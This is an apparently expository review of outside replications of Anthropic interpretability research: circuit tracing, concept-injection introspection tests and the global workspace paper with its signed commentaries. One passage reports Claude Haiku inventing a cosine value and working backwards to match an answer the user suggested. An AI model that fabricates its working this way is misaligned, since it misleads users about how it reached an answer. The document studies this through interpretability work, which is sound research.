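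A public graph on the site, from Hanna and colleagues, repeats the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia describes testing this circuit by steering. Suppressing the "capital" step made Gemma answer "Texas", suppressing the "Texas" step made it answer "Albany", and adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento". Lin considered this strong evidence for the circuit, though not proof.

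### What the joint report found

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, on the Neuronpedia website. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote the opening essay. Hanna, Owen Lewis and Ameisen wrote the section on replications, and concluded that other groups had reproduced many of the original findings. They also found that the graphs generally made sense, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some parts.

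They also acknowledged that the mechanisms in small open models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, which limits what the replications can confirm. Researchers can use a small model to test whether the method finds an intermediate step in recalling a fact, but they can't test whether the method detects planning in a rhyming couplet if the model can't write a decent one.

Four teams compared eleven transcoder designs. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation than transcoders trained separately for each layer, as Anthropic had claimed, though the gap was not dramatic. The teams also trained a transcoder to make the replacement model's output match the original's more closely. For GPT-2, this reduced the mismatch from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of influence that the graphs traced through features rather than errors fell slightly,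 from 0.723 to 0.705, so a closer match in output does not guarantee a better explanation.

Sometimes the errors were so common that researchers couldn't trace the important parts of a circuit. The method also seemed to break up some structures that other researchers had found in models. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table. The joint report attributes this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not its geometric arrangement.

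This bears on a report by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that looks up the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The features evidently affect the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that Haiku's own computation is divided this way. Ameisen and colleagues considered their account and the trigonometric one complementary, and acknowledged that their features might not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

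### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

It is hard to tell when a graph of Haiku is wrong because there is no known-correct explanation of the model to check it against. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* avoids this problem by studying a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to complete the year with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to particular neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Hanna later co-wrote circuit-tracer.

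Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder, with 589,824 features, and wrote its own code for building and pruning graphs. It selected the features that were most influential on the 1711 prompt, then measured which years they promoted as it varied the starting year from 1700 to 1799.

The results partly matched the 2023 work. Many features promoted larger numbers, and some showed patterns similar to those of the known neurons. But the feature with the strongest influence on the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it could promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711. A third, one of the more influential, promoted smaller numbers. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones and responded to phrases such as "pros and cons".

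Goodfire considered this a successful replication because the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. That is a fair judgment of the method's ability to find relevant parts, but someone with only these features would have had trouble working out the simple rule that the neurons follow. Goodfire had selected features using a single prompt and suggested that combining several prompts might give a cleaner result. It also cautioned that its way of measuring a feature's effect was designed for ordinary models and might not suit transcoders.

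### How independent the replications were

All the groups in the joint report had some connection with Anthropic, but they shared different parts of the work.

| Group | Code for tracing | Open models | Connection with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Piotrowski | circuit-tracer | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 4B | Anthropic fellows, with two of the original authors as mentors |
| EleutherAI | Its own library, Attribute | Gelu-4L, GPT-2 and others | Co-authors of the joint report |
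| Goodfire | Its own code | GPT-2 Small | Used Anthropic's display tools; co-authors of the joint report |

Lin writes that Anthropic spent "significant time" helping other organisations implement the method properly. This help makes a failed replication more informative, because the outsiders are less likely to have misunderstood the instructions, but a successful one less informative, because everyone may share the same mistake, as happened with crosscoders. Goodfire and EleutherAI wrote their own code, which protects against bugs in Anthropic's software but not against a weakness in the method itself, such as ignoring how attention patterns form.

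Ameisen, the first author of the methods paper, and Hanna, who had helped build the tools, were two of the three people who wrote that the replications had reproduced many of the findings. An editor would probably not have asked either of them to review that claim. Still, the joint report describes serious failures in some detail. One of its contributors, Neel Nanda, was evidently willing to report disappointing findings, since the DeepMind team he leads had published negative results on SAEs only a few months earlier.

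Once the tools were public, outsiders could examine steps that Anthropic's researchers had taken for granted. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reworks the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B. Its author wanted to group features by how they respond to test prompts, whereas a person sorting them by hand might presume that they are similar. Grouping features is one of the most subjective steps in Anthropic's method. By 2026, according to Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer also supported transcoders that researchers at Meta had trained.

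### Support for the method and support for claims about Haiku

These replications are good evidence that circuit tracing can find meaningful intermediate steps in several open models, but much weaker evidence about Haiku. The Dallas result on Gemma makes it more plausible that Haiku also uses Texas as an intermediate step, but someone would have to rerun the intervention on Haiku's weights to check the 97% figure for Sacramento.

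Outsiders could test some of Anthropic's other claims about Haiku through its text output. In one case study, the researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, which gives 4. The graph suggested that it had worked backwards from the answer in the prompt. When the researchers gave 1, 2 or 3 as the answer instead, Haiku changed its value for the cosine to fit.

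Anyone with ordinary access to Haiku could have repeated that last test with other numbers and calculations. Doing so could have shown how often Haiku adjusts its working to agree with the user, which a few selected examples can't show. But Haiku's written answers alone would not show whether it used the particular features in Anthropic's graph.

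## Introspection in Claude (2025): what replications on open models confirmed and disputed

When a model explains how it reached an answer, it may be making the explanation up. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can report accurately on their own internal states, and concluded in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that they sometimes can. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude, but several groups tried the same method on open-weight models over the following year.

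The replications on open models bear on three separate claims: that models can detect when someone has tampered with their activations, that they can identify the concept involved, and, most ambitiously, that this is introspection and not just a general sense that something is odd. The detection claim has held up fairly well and the identification claim much less well, while researchers still disagree about whether the models are introspecting.

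### The concept injection experiment

Lindsey's method, concept injection, combines steering with a question about the steering. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply began. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves what is distinctive about bread:

*v*(bread) = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(other words)

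Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply, and on control trials added nothing.

Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because steering towards bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" for no apparent reason, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

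Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials. This was at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so the rate under less favourable settings was lower. None of the Claude models that Anthropic had released claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. (A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result.)

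Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. Injection might make a model say "yes" to anything, but it did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Random vectors worked much less well, producing claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials even at a size equivalent to strength 8 rather than the usual 2.

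Lindsey acknowledged that the model usually failed, that the setting was artificial, and that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised. Lindsey also warned that the model might have invented other details in its description, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". The paper sets out four criteria for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, must depend on the state it describes, and must not rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely translate the state into words. Lindsey acknowledged not having directly tested this last criterion.

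In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's response. Claude normally called the word an accident, but if Lindsey had injected the bread vector into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. Most outside work has focused on the injected-thought test.

### The first replications and the problem of "yes"

Theia Vogel (vgel) tried concept injection on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (December 2025). Vogel injected a concept while the model processed an opening message and a preset reply, then removed it before asking whether the model detected an injection. The model therefore could not infer the injection from text it had written under its influence. It answered "no", but injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%.

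The effect grew when Vogel added a passage explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" then rose from 0.76% to 53%. With meaningless filler text of the same length, it reached only about 4%.

Vogel repeated Lindsey's check for a general bias toward "yes", using questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The average probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, but such small percentages can hide a large bias. If injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by 100 on every question, a probability of 1% would rise to about 50%, while one of 0.001% would rise only to 0.1%, and the model would seem to react only to the first question.

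Comparing odds avoids this problem. With the explanatory passage, Vogel's "cat" injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 150 on the question about injected thoughts and by about 5 on the unrelated questions. A uniform bias can't account for that difference. Without the passage, the injection multiplied the odds by only about 3.5, which a bias could easily explain.

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Victor Godet, a physicist at the CNRS in Paris, reports that injection generally biased other models' answers. It shifted Mistral 22B's answers to a control question in the same pattern as its answers about injected thoughts, and Godet reports the same effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also treats a simple yes-or-no test as inadequate and describes harder tasks, such as identifying which of two sentences received the stronger injection. The model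 could do this when the injection was in an early layer, but not in a late one.

Godet later asked small models to say where in a text the injection was. This is a much better test, because a tendency to say "yes" doesn't help a model choose the right place. Godet had expected the experiment to fail, and reported that its success "has updated me quite a bit".

In February 2026, Vogel and three colleagues extended the blog post into a paper, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026), which tested nine concepts with 24 combinations of prompts. With the explanatory document, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Injection shifted answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. It shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts these answers shifted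 more than the answer to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that injection disturbs any uncertain answer.

With the explanatory document, the model was right 70% of the time when the researchers correctly told it that they had altered its activations, and 84% of the time when they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the document works by teaching models to introspect.

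### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked their Qwen model to choose the injected concept from a list. They measured, in bits, how much its choices revealed about the right answer. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and guessing would give 0. The explanatory document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66. Under that prompt, the model almost always picked "programming" when that was the right answer, but it never picked "cats" or "bread", the two concepts in Vogel's original post.

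Larger models do worse when they have to name the concept without a list. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026). Both models often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a model had access to the concept, its wrong guesses would be related to it. Their grading weakens this argument. They told the grader to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, so a related guess would rarely have counted as wrong. But even with such generous grading, Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent replies at any layer, so its access to the content must be poor.

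The other experiments are more convincing. When steering stopped before the model began its reply, the model reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the middle or late layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 43 words at one of the layers tested. This suggests that the model first detects that something is wrong and then makes a guess, and that continued steering sometimes puts the right word into its reply.

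Macar, Yang and colleagues (March 2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B uses different mechanisms to detect an injected concept and to identify it. By default, some features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no". Injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers.

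The researchers also tested whether some vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If there were only one such direction, steering from concept A towards concept B and steering from B towards A could not both trigger a report. Steering in both directions did trigger reports for 23.3% of pairs drawn from the concepts that Gemma detected well, so the explanation must be more complicated than a single "yes" direction.

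The rates in these papers are not strictly comparable, because the researchers graded replies differently and chose different layers and strengths.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not separated here | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9%, at a different layer | 0 of 30 |
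| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

Qwen and Llama each produced no false alarms in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Detection rates of 30% to 50% are still far above any plausible false-alarm rate.

A model's ability to detect injections depends heavily on its training. Before Gemma's developers trained it to act as an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. OLMo's developers have released a version from each stage of training, and the model could tell trials with an injection from those without only after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Models also seem to learn to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing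 requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose, to 7.3%.

The groups that took up Lindsey's question were less independent than *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) claims. It counts at least five within months and treats their work as independent because they cite Lindsey and not each other. But Lederman and Mahowald discuss several of the other papers and thank Lindsey for helpful discussions. Macar and colleagues include Lindsey and Ameisen, both of Anthropic, so theirs isn't an outside replication. The agreement that models detect injections better than they identify them is still fairly strong evidence, because it covers several model families.

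### How Lederman and Mahowald revised their interpretation

Lederman and Mahowald went further than Lindsey in testing for bias by keeping the wording of the experiment but asking about things that could not be true. With a strong injection at one of the layers where the detection effect was clearest, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel its hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of injected thoughts were more common than either, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

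In another control, they injected a concept into Qwen, showed it a conversation between a researcher and a different model, and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. Qwen had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. At some early layers it answered "yes" much less often for the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had "direct access" to its own state.

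The researchers later noticed that their prompt asking about another model was much longer than the one asking about Qwen itself. When they made the prompt about Qwen equally long, Qwen's detection rate at the early layers also fell. Shortening the prompt about another model produced many more false reports, though often still fewer than the short prompt about Qwen. They concluded that prompt length had caused the original gap, and they became less confident in direct access.

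The main text of the current version includes a warning that the interpretation has changed, and Appendix M, "Direct Access?", gives the new experiments and the reasons for the change. Older versions of a claim can still circulate after a correction like this. A critical paper from May 2026 lists the work in its references as "Dissociating direct access from inference in AI introspection", although its own text describes the newer argument.

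### The control that separates introspection from a sense that something is odd

In every trial where Lindsey injected a concept, the injection altered the model's activations and also put the model in an unusual state. A model that could detect only the unusual state would score the same as one that could detect the alteration itself. In the critical paper *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated the two by adding trials in which the model's state was unusual but nobody had altered its activations.

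On the "gaslight" trials, the prompt began with a long series of statements such as "You are obsessed with X". A model that can specifically detect tampering with its activations should report an injection only on the injection trials, while a model that detects oddness in general should report an injection on both kinds of trial.

They ran this control in two ways. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials. It reported one on 10.9% of injection trials and on 48.5% of gaslight trials, which used only text. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

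This is strong evidence that "yes" does not mean "someone altered my activations", but weaker evidence that the models were sensing oddness. The gaslight text also told the model to bring up the concept in every response, and the question asked for a concept only if the answer was "injection". A model could have said "injection" because it was following instructions.

The version with three answers avoids some of this, because the model could also choose "prompt manipulation". Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers under one of the two prompts:

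| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When they injected a concept, Llama usually reported that something had happened, but it was almost equally likely to give either explanation. This is consistent with Llama detecting that something was odd without identifying what. The last row fits this account less well, because Llama answered "nothing" more than half the time although the manipulation was in the text. Perhaps it didn't detect anything odd in the text, or didn't understand the choice. Under the other prompt, Llama did about as badly overall but strongly favoured the answer "injection".

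The choice of layer also limits how far the result applies to Claude. For each model, Singh and colleagues used the layer where that model detected injections best. For Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80, while Claude did best about two-thirds of the way through its layers. A change that early, before the model has done much processing, may resemble a change to the text itself, which would make the two kinds of trial harder to tell apart.

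Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, but they say a model could pass their test without it. Suppose that injection makes activations unusually large, and the model has a simple rule that produces the words "my activations were altered" whenever they exceed a threshold. Its reports would be reliable, but nothing in the model would represent its own state as a state. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation, which is close to Lindsey's untested fourth criterion.

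In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal change can itself be introspection, as long as the report depends on the change, doesn't come from reading the text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and had the model give the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the model's first output, so they didn't need another model to grade it.

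The three open models chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size instead, accuracy fell below chance. When they put the concept's word into the text without injecting anything, the models rarely pointed to it, so the models weren't simply responding to the word.

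That last control partly answers Singh and colleagues, but a word in a list isn't as odd as a page of claims that everything is about bread. A harder test would place something equally strange in the text at one position and inject a concept at another. Zou and colleagues have better evidence on direct translation. They found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a change, and another that helps select the position. Restoring the first group to its normal state made the model answer "none" more often, even when the second group still carried the location.

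Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Both sides could agree that a model detects a disturbance through one mechanism and reports it through another, yet disagree about whether to call that introspection. But experiments can test whether models can tell tampering from strange text, and the open models that researchers have tested so far do this badly.

### Whether a referee could have asked for these controls

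Lindsey had already run several controls that a good referee would request, including the unrelated questions and the random vectors. Most of the controls that later changed the interpretation of the results would have been easy to add. The questions about hands and cows, the question about another model, and the gaslight text require only new prompts, and Anthropic already had the software and the model.

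The original paper contained a clue to the problem with identification. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. According to a footnote, one of them, a version of Opus 4, most often named "apple" and "elephant". A referee who noticed this could have asked how often the released models also named "apple" when they misidentified a thought that had been injected.

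It is less certain that a referee would have thought of the gaslight control. Psychologists have known since at least the 1970s that people confidently invent explanations for their own behaviour, and Singh and colleagues based their argument on that research. A referee from psychology might well have seen the gap, but a machine-learning conference wouldn't necessarily have chosen one. Referees do sometimes ask for new experiments of this kind. For example, Singh and colleagues ran an extra analysis of a different introspection test because a reviewer suggested it.

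A referee could also have objected to the title. Lindsey defined "introspective awareness" narrowly and disclaimed any conclusion about human-like self-awareness, but Singh and colleagues point out that readers could take the phrase to mean more than that. A title about detecting injected concepts would have described the evidence more accurately.

However, publishing early let outsiders start work. Vogel's post appeared within two months and the gaslight control within seven. Some of this work has also gone to major machine-learning conferences. ICML lists *Latent Introspection*, and Macar and colleagues presented their paper at an ICLR workshop.

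### What outsiders still cannot check on Claude

The replications make it plausible that Opus 4.1 detects injections, but they can't confirm the 20% figure. They also make it harder to interpret Lindsey's finding that the most capable Claude models did best. Singh and colleagues note that if detection rates measured introspection, the much older Llama 3.1 70B would be considerably better at it than Claude. Differences in grading, training and willingness to say "yes" could all affect such a comparison.

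Anthropic could answer some of the open questions without a new experiment by publishing all the replies from the original trials. Outsiders could then count how often Claude detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and check whether its wrong guesses clustered on a few common words. Testing Claude with the questions about hands or about another model would require new injections, which only Anthropic can perform.

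Half of the gaslight control needs only text, so outsiders with ordinary access to a Claude model could run it by adding the gaslight statements to Lindsey's prompt and asking whether the model detects an injected thought. If Claude often answered "yes", its reports on Lindsey's injection trials would be much weaker evidence that it can detect tampering. If it answered "no", someone at Anthropic would still have to run the other half, with injections and all three answers available, to find out whether Claude can tell injected thoughts from gaslight statements.

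## The global workspace paper (2026): signed outside reviews published with the research

In July 2026, nine months after its introspection paper, Anthropic made a broader claim about what Claude can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of representations that it can put into words, control on request and reason with, while most of its processing takes place outside them. Anthropic published three signed reviews with the paper. The reviewers had seen drafts, and one had already tried some of the experiments on an open-weight model.

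The comparison in the title comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all the processors can use it. Gurnee and colleagues made a claim about access consciousness, which means only that information is available for reasoning, action and report. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

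### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction in a model's activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. In most texts, a small push in that direction makes the model more likely to say the token at some later point. The direction that does this for "spider" probably stands for spiders.

Let *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) be the activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*. For each layer, the researchers calculated

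*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It gives the change in each number at the final layer, at token *t′*, for a tiny change in each number at layer *ℓ*, at token *t*. The average covers the current token and all later ones, in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read a set of activations *h*, the researchers then calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*ℓ*) *h*))

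Here *J*(*ℓ*) estimates what the activations contribute to the final layer, norm rescales the result, *W* gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The model already uses norm and *W* to choose its next word, so only *J* is new. The logit lens, an older method that leaves *J* out, works well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones.

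Averaging across texts separates what a direction stands for from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose the push raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every text, and raises the score of "eight" by 0.9 only in the 1% of texts that contain a question about legs. The averages are 0.5 and 0.009, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that they can build from a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, so when Claude read emails that offered an opportunity for blackmail, the concept appeared as "black".

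### Replacing a spider with an ant

In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Answering correctly requires identifying the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers.

The researchers then exchanged the spider and ant directions. Suppose the activations contain 3 units of the spider direction and 0.5 units of the ant direction. The swap gives

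*h*(new) = *h* − 2.5 *v*(spider) + 2.5 *v*(ant)

which leaves 0.5 units of spider and 3 of ant, and changes nothing else. Claude's most likely answer went from 8 to 6.

On 50 similar prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the spider direction contained some of the answer "8". In that case, swapping the animals should have worked at the same depth as swapping the numbers. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that Claude uses the animal to find the number.

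The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. This is good evidence that the lens finds something Claude uses, not just something an outside observer can read.

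Other processing seems to bypass the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

Some concepts fit the account poorly. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for facts about it. Swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps of numbers failed in all 48. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them.

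### How Anthropic chose the reviewers

Anthropic invited three commentaries by seven people:

- Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists in Paris who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the paper.
- Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Derek Shiller, their co-author, worked at Rethink Priorities and was about to join them.
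- Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

In 2022, Anthropic invited comments from interpretability researchers. For the 2026 paper, it also asked people who knew the neuroscience and philosophy behind its comparison. A machine-learning conference probably would not have found better qualified reviewers, but an independent editor might have worried about their conflicts of interest. Dehaene and Naccache stood to gain if their theory of the brain also explained language models. Nanda works for a competitor, so he has little reason to flatter Anthropic, but he used to work at Anthropic and contributed to its induction heads paper.

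Dehaene also acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.8 had helped with the first draft of the neuroscientists' commentary. It is odd for a company's product to help write a review of research on its products, though readers know about it only because Dehaene said so.

The paper thanks 23 people for feedback on earlier versions, including all seven commentators. The other 16 include Michael Graziano, known for attention schema theory, another account of consciousness that the paper discusses. Readers can't see what these 16 objected to.

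### Experiments that followed the neuroscientists' questions

Dehaene and Naccache corresponded with Jack Lindsey in late May and early June 2026, while Anthropic was still revising the paper. In their commentary, they marked the passages that discuss analyses Anthropic added after they wrote their first draft. Readers can therefore see which doubts came first and how Anthropic responded, something few journals offer.

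Dehaene and Naccache called the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but objected that Anthropic had not fully demonstrated ignition, the abrupt, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. Even a stimulus just at the threshold of awareness either enters fully or does not enter at all.

A later analysis tested something similar. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries:

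(1 − α) *e*(country B) + α *e*(country A)

As α rose from 0 to 1, activations in early layers moved smoothly from B to A, while those from about 38% of the way through the model onward stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other. The main measurement didn't use the J-lens, so the lens can't have created the effect. But activations outside the J-space also switched sharply, though somewhat later and less cleanly. The experiment shows that Claude settles on one interpretation in its middle layers, but it is weaker evidence that the J-space is responsible.

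Dehaene and Naccache also thought the J-space held too much. Gurnee and colleagues had found about 25 active directions at a time, whereas people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. The neuroscientists suspected that many directions represented aspects of the same thing, and an added experiment supported this. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, and just one or two in any layer. After it read the first few words of a list of animals, nearly the whole set appeared, including animals that came later in the list.

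In another added experiment, Claude copied a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and calculating 3² − 2. The answer reached the top of the lens readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the calculation was the only extra task. People also do worse when they attempt two demanding tasks at once, though Dehaene and Naccache considered Claude's decline moderate.

They also suggested a test that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. The researchers gave Claude descriptions such as a trip with "croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower", and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the France direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Across 63 such items,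 the early representation seemed necessary for Claude to hold back the obvious answer.

These are substantial experiments that a journal editor would have been pleased to get from refereeing, but Anthropic decided which suggestions to take up. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether Claude notices when a repeated sequence breaks its overall pattern, which seems to require consciousness in people, but they mention no result. They report only preliminary results for another proposal, about linking the first and last words of a sequence across a gap.

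The reviewers ended with differences between Claude and humans that more experiments on Claude would not remove. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and its activity stops when it is not producing text. They still thought Claude had many of the ingredients of consciousness under their own account, which is purely computational.

### Whether the representations form a workspace

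Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separated three claims that a reader might take from the paper's title:

| Claim | What it requires | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A privileged set | Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning | Strong support |
| A privileged stream | Those representations also share mechanisms and influence one another | Suggestive evidence, not yet convincing |
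| A workspace as the theory describes it | The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them | Not shown |

They did not object to the term "global workspace" but expected many readers to assume that Anthropic had found a single mechanism. Claude might instead use largely unrelated mechanisms to make some representations available for arithmetic and others for creative writing.

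Butlin and colleagues also saw a possible selection effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the model amplify J-lens directions unusually strongly, and took this as a sign of broadcasting. But the lens selects directions by their influence on later output, so one would expect them to be influential. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content from token to token. Butlin and colleagues considered this the right kind of evidence for shared machinery, but inconclusive because the reported scores were averages, so a head that copied only a fragment of the J-space could still score well.

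They worried that the paper might underestimate the workspace's capacity, the opposite of the neuroscientists' concern. A concept that needs several tokens has no J-lens direction of its own, so the lens might miss part of what the workspace holds. Both concerns could be right, since a count of directions can include duplicates and still leave concepts out.

The group called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models yet from mechanistic interpretability, but remained highly uncertain whether Claude has any subjective experience. Some theories require a living body or biological cells, and experiments on activations cannot settle whether those theories are correct.

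### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Nanda also posted his commentary online as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He was convinced that Claude has what he called a cognitive space, a working memory for the intermediate steps of a computation. He was also convinced that the J-lens is a better way to read it than the logit lens. He was less sure how useful the lens would be in practice, and had no strong opinion on the comparison with human consciousness. He doubted some details of the layer structure and thought they might not carry over to other models.

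Anthropic had sent Nanda an advance draft. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he was mentoring, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They used 25 texts of 128 tokens, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. The smaller sample probably made little difference, because Gurnee and colleagues had found that a lens built from ten texts beat the older methods. Nanda's team had to write new test questions suited to Qwen's abilities.

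| Test | Anthropic's result on Claude | Nanda's result on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the item that the model has chosen to name | New item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials | Weak but positive effect |
| Hold a concept in mind while copying text | Concept often appeared in the readout | Moderate success |
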